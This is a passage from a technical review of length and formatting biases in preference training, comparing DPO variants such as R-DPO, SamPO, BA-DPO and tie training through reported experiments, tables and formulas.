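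It is enough to compare the two trained models on their own answers, measuring true quality and every surface feature of interest. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, and it requires a reliable measure of true quality, which is missing from the dispute over length. But looking at a model's own answers is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that DPO's reward correlated with length on generated answers and hardly at all on the training data.

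The experiments in the paper concern separate reward models. The main one trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted a fixed amount per token from the reward. It used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each. From no penalty to the strongest one, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and became a poorer guide to whether it was right. (The chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, measured by AUROC, fell from 0.72 to 0.65.)

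Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. The paper's explanation is that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged text as confident. That fits the rise in confidence, but the rise is small compared with the 15-point loss in accuracy. The penalty may have damaged the model's recall in some other way and raised confidence as a side effect. R-DPO's derivation starts from the same penalised reward, so it could cause a similar loss, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

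Another set of tests retried two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection, which draws several answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. One of the corrections fits a curve to the relation between reward and length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval questions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the answers were pooled. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of these four, the new bias was stronger than the original. On GSM8K, all five ended up favouring longer answers. Across the tests, length-controlled win rates fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others. A correction can therefore remove most of the pooled correlation while reversing the length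 preference on one kind of task and strengthening it on another.

Length can be associated with sycophancy as well as with formatting and confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* also analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A correction that favours short answers might therefore make a model more sycophantic, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

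The paper surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to show that its correction had succeeded. Twelve reported that the trained model gave better answers, but did not report how the full range of other features changed. None measured the trained model's confidence.

### Length corrections on votes from 227 annotators

The most direct evidence on DPO itself comes from Ferrara and colleagues, who used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments on 10,461 pairs of answers. Four of 227 annotators judged each pair. Ferrara and colleagues call an answer long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. One answer was long in 59% of judgments, and it won 73% of those.

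They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with full fine-tuning and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Each method ran with three random seeds at $\beta = 0.1$, starting from a shared SFT model. Their own method, BA-DPO, adds a learned bias term to the DPO logit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + \theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)\big]$$

As before, $\delta$ marks a long answer and $\theta_k$ is the bias of annotator $k$. At $\theta_k = 0.8$, a pair with a long chosen answer starts training with a gradient weight of 0.31, and one with a long rejected answer starts at 0.69. BA-DPO learns $\theta$ during training, whereas the developer sets $\alpha$ in R-DPO. The pooled version of BA-DPO learns one $\theta$ for all annotators, and the other version adds a deviation for each annotator.

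Besides answer length, the experiments measured a held-out gap. This is the accuracy with which the model's implicit reward predicts annotators' choices on new pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on new pairs of similar length. A positive gap indicates that the model has learned to favour longer answers, and a negative gap that it has learned to favour shorter ones. The judge in the table is a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, and its scores can be compared only within a column.

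| Method | 0.5B: tokens | Gap | Judge | 8B: tokens | Gap | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 289 | – | −1.34 | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | −0.66 | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | −0.74 | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | −0.76 | 383 | 0.061 | 6.70 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 0.019 | −0.66 | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| BA-DPO, per annotator | 335 | 0.001 | −0.78 | 347 | 0.046 | 6.10 |

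R-DPO removed 77% of the length that DPO had added to the smaller model's answers and 89% for the larger model. But its gap was about −0.04 on both models, with narrow confidence intervals, so the penalty had reversed the preference. An $\alpha$ of 0.005 is at the low end of the values Park and colleagues used, but it cancels the annotators' preference for long answers (0.99 in log-odds) when two answers differ by about 200 tokens, and it overcorrects when they differ by more.

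SamPO left most of the length preference in place. On the 0.5B model, its answers were 36 tokens longer than DPO's, whereas Lu and colleagues reported the opposite for their 8B and 13B models. On the 8B model, the 5-token difference was within the noise. SamPO did weaken the preference for length on existing pairs, where its gap was smaller than DPO's on both models, but it didn't shorten the answers the models wrote.

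BA-DPO removed 45 to 51% of the added length and brought the gap close to zero on the smaller model. A third model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results. It is unclear whether zero is the right target, because the annotators' votes aren't enough to determine how much of their preference for length is bias. If long answers are often really better, an unbiased model should predict the votes more accurately when lengths differ.

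On the 8B model, the judge's scores rise with answer length, so they can't show whether R-DPO's answers were worse than DPO's or only shorter. On the 0.5B model, R-DPO wrote 74 fewer tokens, and the differences between the trained models' scores are within the noise.

Ferrara and colleagues also report the accuracies behind the gap for a separate set of 0.5B runs, which used an earlier SFT model. The last column estimates how often each model ranks the longer answer first. A model that always did so would predict 73% of the votes on those pairs, and one that never did would predict 27%, so a model's accuracy shows roughly how often it does. The estimate assumes that only length helps the model predict these votes.

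| Method | Tokens | Accuracy, similar length | Accuracy, different length | Ranks longer answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 385 | 52.1% | 64.0% | 80% |
| SamPO | 418 | 51.5% | 61.7% | 75% |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 339 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 56% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 310 | 51.7% | 46.9% | 43% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.02 | 138 | 46.7% | 28.7% | 4% |

The third column helps show whether length corrections improve answers, because it is one of the few measurements of what a corrected model has learned apart from length. If relying on length had kept DPO from learning what else raters value, the corrected models should predict votes better than DPO on pairs of similar length. DPO's accuracy on those pairs was 52.1%, barely above chance, and none of the corrected models scored higher. However, a 0.5B model may be too small to learn much besides length from these votes, the raters often disagree, and with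 about 1,250 similar-length judgments the test could miss a two-point improvement. The R-DPO and SamPO rows also come from single runs.

### Whether formatting takes over

The annotators in MultiPref favoured Markdown as strongly as length, preferring answers with it to answers without it at log-odds of 0.98. Yet DPO barely changed how often the models used it. The rate rose from 58.3% to 61.8% on the 0.5B model, with a confidence interval of about five points either way, and from 56.0% to 56.7% on the 8B model. These rates adjust for answer length, so a model can't lower its rate simply by writing less. One reason for the small change may be that only 26% of judgments involved a difference in Markdown, compared with 59% for length.

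Ferrara and colleagues measured Markdown in the answers of the same R-DPO and SamPO models without retraining them.

| Method | 0.5B: Markdown rate | Gap | 8B: Markdown rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.3% | – | 56.0% | – |
| DPO | 61.8% | 0.066 | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 63.4% | −0.039 | 56.8% | −0.031 |
| SamPO | 63.6% | 0.053 | 56.9% | 0.040 |
| BA-DPO for formatting, pooled | 59.2% | 0.004 | 53.6% | 0.033 |

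At this penalty, R-DPO's Markdown rate is within the noise of DPO's on both models, and so is SamPO's. Formatting therefore did not increase in place of length. The gap compares pairs that differ in Markdown with pairs that don't. SamPO kept 80% of DPO's gap on the 0.5B model and 60% on the 8B one, so correcting for length left much of the formatting preference intact. R-DPO's gap became negative, probably because formatted answers tend to be longer and the model now disfavoured length. The confidence interval for R-DPO's gap reaches zero on the 0.5B model and nearly does on the 8B one.

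With a stronger penalty ($\alpha = 0.02$), R-DPO's answers on the 0.5B model shrank to 138 tokens, 157 fewer than the SFT model's, and the judge scored them lower than the SFT model's answers (−1.49 against −1.15). The Markdown rate rose to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO in the same set of runs. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to formatting.

This is the only sign in their MultiPref experiments that formatting replaced length, and it comes from one run of a 0.5B model that had broken down. The length adjustment also becomes fragile when answers are this short, because it gives the few long answers heavy weight to match the SFT model's range of lengths. The same penalty did not collapse the 7B model trained by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, which still wrote about 2,000 characters per answer after three rounds. The 0.5B result is better evidence that an excessive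 penalty damages a small model than that length corrections generally increase formatting.

An experiment with artificial biases gives a clearer case of one bias bringing back another. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, preferred names common among women and names common among Black Americans. The SFT model used each kind about half of the time. After DPO, the 0.5B model gave 96% probability to women's names and 99% to names common among Black Americans. BA-DPO with a bias term for each attribute lowered these to 55% and 61%. With a term for gender only, they were 84% and 99%, so BA-DPO removed only 28% of the gender shift. A first name signals both gender and race, and the model's signatures became concentrated on the names of Black women. Length and formatting are less tightly linked than this, and the gender-only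 result comes from a single run, but the experiment shows that under DPO an uncorrected feature can bring back a corrected one.

R-DPO and SamPO removed at most 5% of either name preference. This is unsurprising because neither method has a term that could affect a signature, but it shows how narrow the corrections are.

### Style shortcuts under length normalization

Data from a few sources can contain style shortcuts that length normalization doesn't address. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied preference pairs from just two models, with the larger model's answer as the chosen one. If the larger model uses a feature such as bold text in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

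$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time, and more data from the same two models doesn't change this. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens doesn't help either, since it doesn't change which answer has the bold text.

They started from the preference dataset that the Allen Institute built for its OLMo 2 1B model, in which several models wrote the answers and a language model ranked them. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, repeating this with five different pairs. They trained on the original and the new datasets with the length-normalized DPO loss. The table shows the change in average benchmark score from before training, in percentage points, across four benchmarks for OLMo 2 and seven for the other models.

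| Trained model | Average, original data | Average, single pairs | GSM8K, original data | GSM8K, single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | +6.29 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +3.64 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +0.91 | +1.49 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +1.67 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | −0.08 | −0.27 |

Single pairs gave smaller average gains for all five models. On GSM8K, the difference was large for OLMo 2, for which the original data was designed, and smaller for Qwen2. It was slight or absent for the other three, and Gemma did marginally better with single pairs.

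Length was an obvious shortcut in the data from some of the model pairs. In the data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, and the median difference was 510 characters. But two pairs of OLMo 2 models gave answers that hardly differed in length, and their data also gave poor results. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on GSM8K answers from one of these pairs and from another pair, using 11 style features other than length, such as bold text, bullet points and the hash marks that precede a final answer. The classifier separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83% for one pair and 100% for the other, where 50% is chance.

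In training, the models also ranked single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original data, without a matching gain on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were learning the style differences, but they didn't test this by removing the style features from the data. They also had no plain DPO runs, so their results show that style shortcuts can persist under length normalization, but not that normalization makes models rely on them more. The two kinds of data also differ in more than style, because a judge ranked the original answers while size alone decided the order in the single pairs.

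Adding more sources helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, ranked roughly by benchmark performance rather than by a judge. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5, but didn't improve for Mistral. Most of the improvement came from IFEval, which tests instruction following. With many sources, bold text may mark the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another, so it becomes a less useful shortcut.

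### Bias terms and tie training

A developer who knows which features raters overvalue can give each feature a bias term, as in BA-DPO. This removed 81 to 95% of the shift from the planted name biases. With formatting as the declared feature, it nearly closed the gap on the 0.5B model and halved it on the 8B model.

The bias terms have to learn faster than the language model. When a test on the 0.5B model raised the language model's learning rate fourfold, the method removed 72% and 55% of the two name biases, down from 93% and 84%. Giving every annotator an independent term, with no shared average, removed only 17% of the added length, because each term learned from one person's votes. The developer also has to list every relevant feature in advance, and a program must be able to detect each one in the text.

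Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose, changes the data instead of the loss. The developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the unwanted features, and labels the winner at random. These pairs teach the model nothing about quality, but they penalise any reliance on the unwanted features, since a model that uses them will be wrong on half of the ties. Under simplifying assumptions, the weight on the features shrinks to at most

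$$\frac{s\lambda_0}{s\lambda_0 + (1-s)\sigma^2}$$

of its original size, where $s$ is the share of ordinary pairs, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the features differ within ordinary pairs and within ties. With 25% ties, the weight falls to 75% if the ties differ as much as ordinary pairs do, and to 37.5% if $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$. Ties therefore work best when the two answers differ sharply.

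Suppose again that the longer answer wins 60% of ordinary pairs, and add an equal number of ties with the same difference in length. The longer answer now wins 55% overall. In the earlier toy model, DPO then favours the longer answer by a factor of about 7, down from about 58.

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model with synthetic preferences between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size were correlated with quality only in the training data. With plain DPO, the model chose the better hotel 92.3% of the time on data like the training set, 74.0% when the correlation was absent and 64.2% when it was reversed. With tie training, the figures were 92.4%, 82.9% and 86.7%. Tie training thus made the model much less dependent on the irrelevant features without reducing its accuracy on data like the training set.

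The hotel test didn't involve answer length, and its designers knew exactly which features mattered. Equal-quality pairs are fairly easy to make for formatting, since a program can strip the Markdown from an answer without changing the words. They are much harder to make for length, because a longer version may add new details, as in the sample rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues printed. If the longer answer in a supposed tie is more complete, labelling the pair at random trains the model to ignore completeness.
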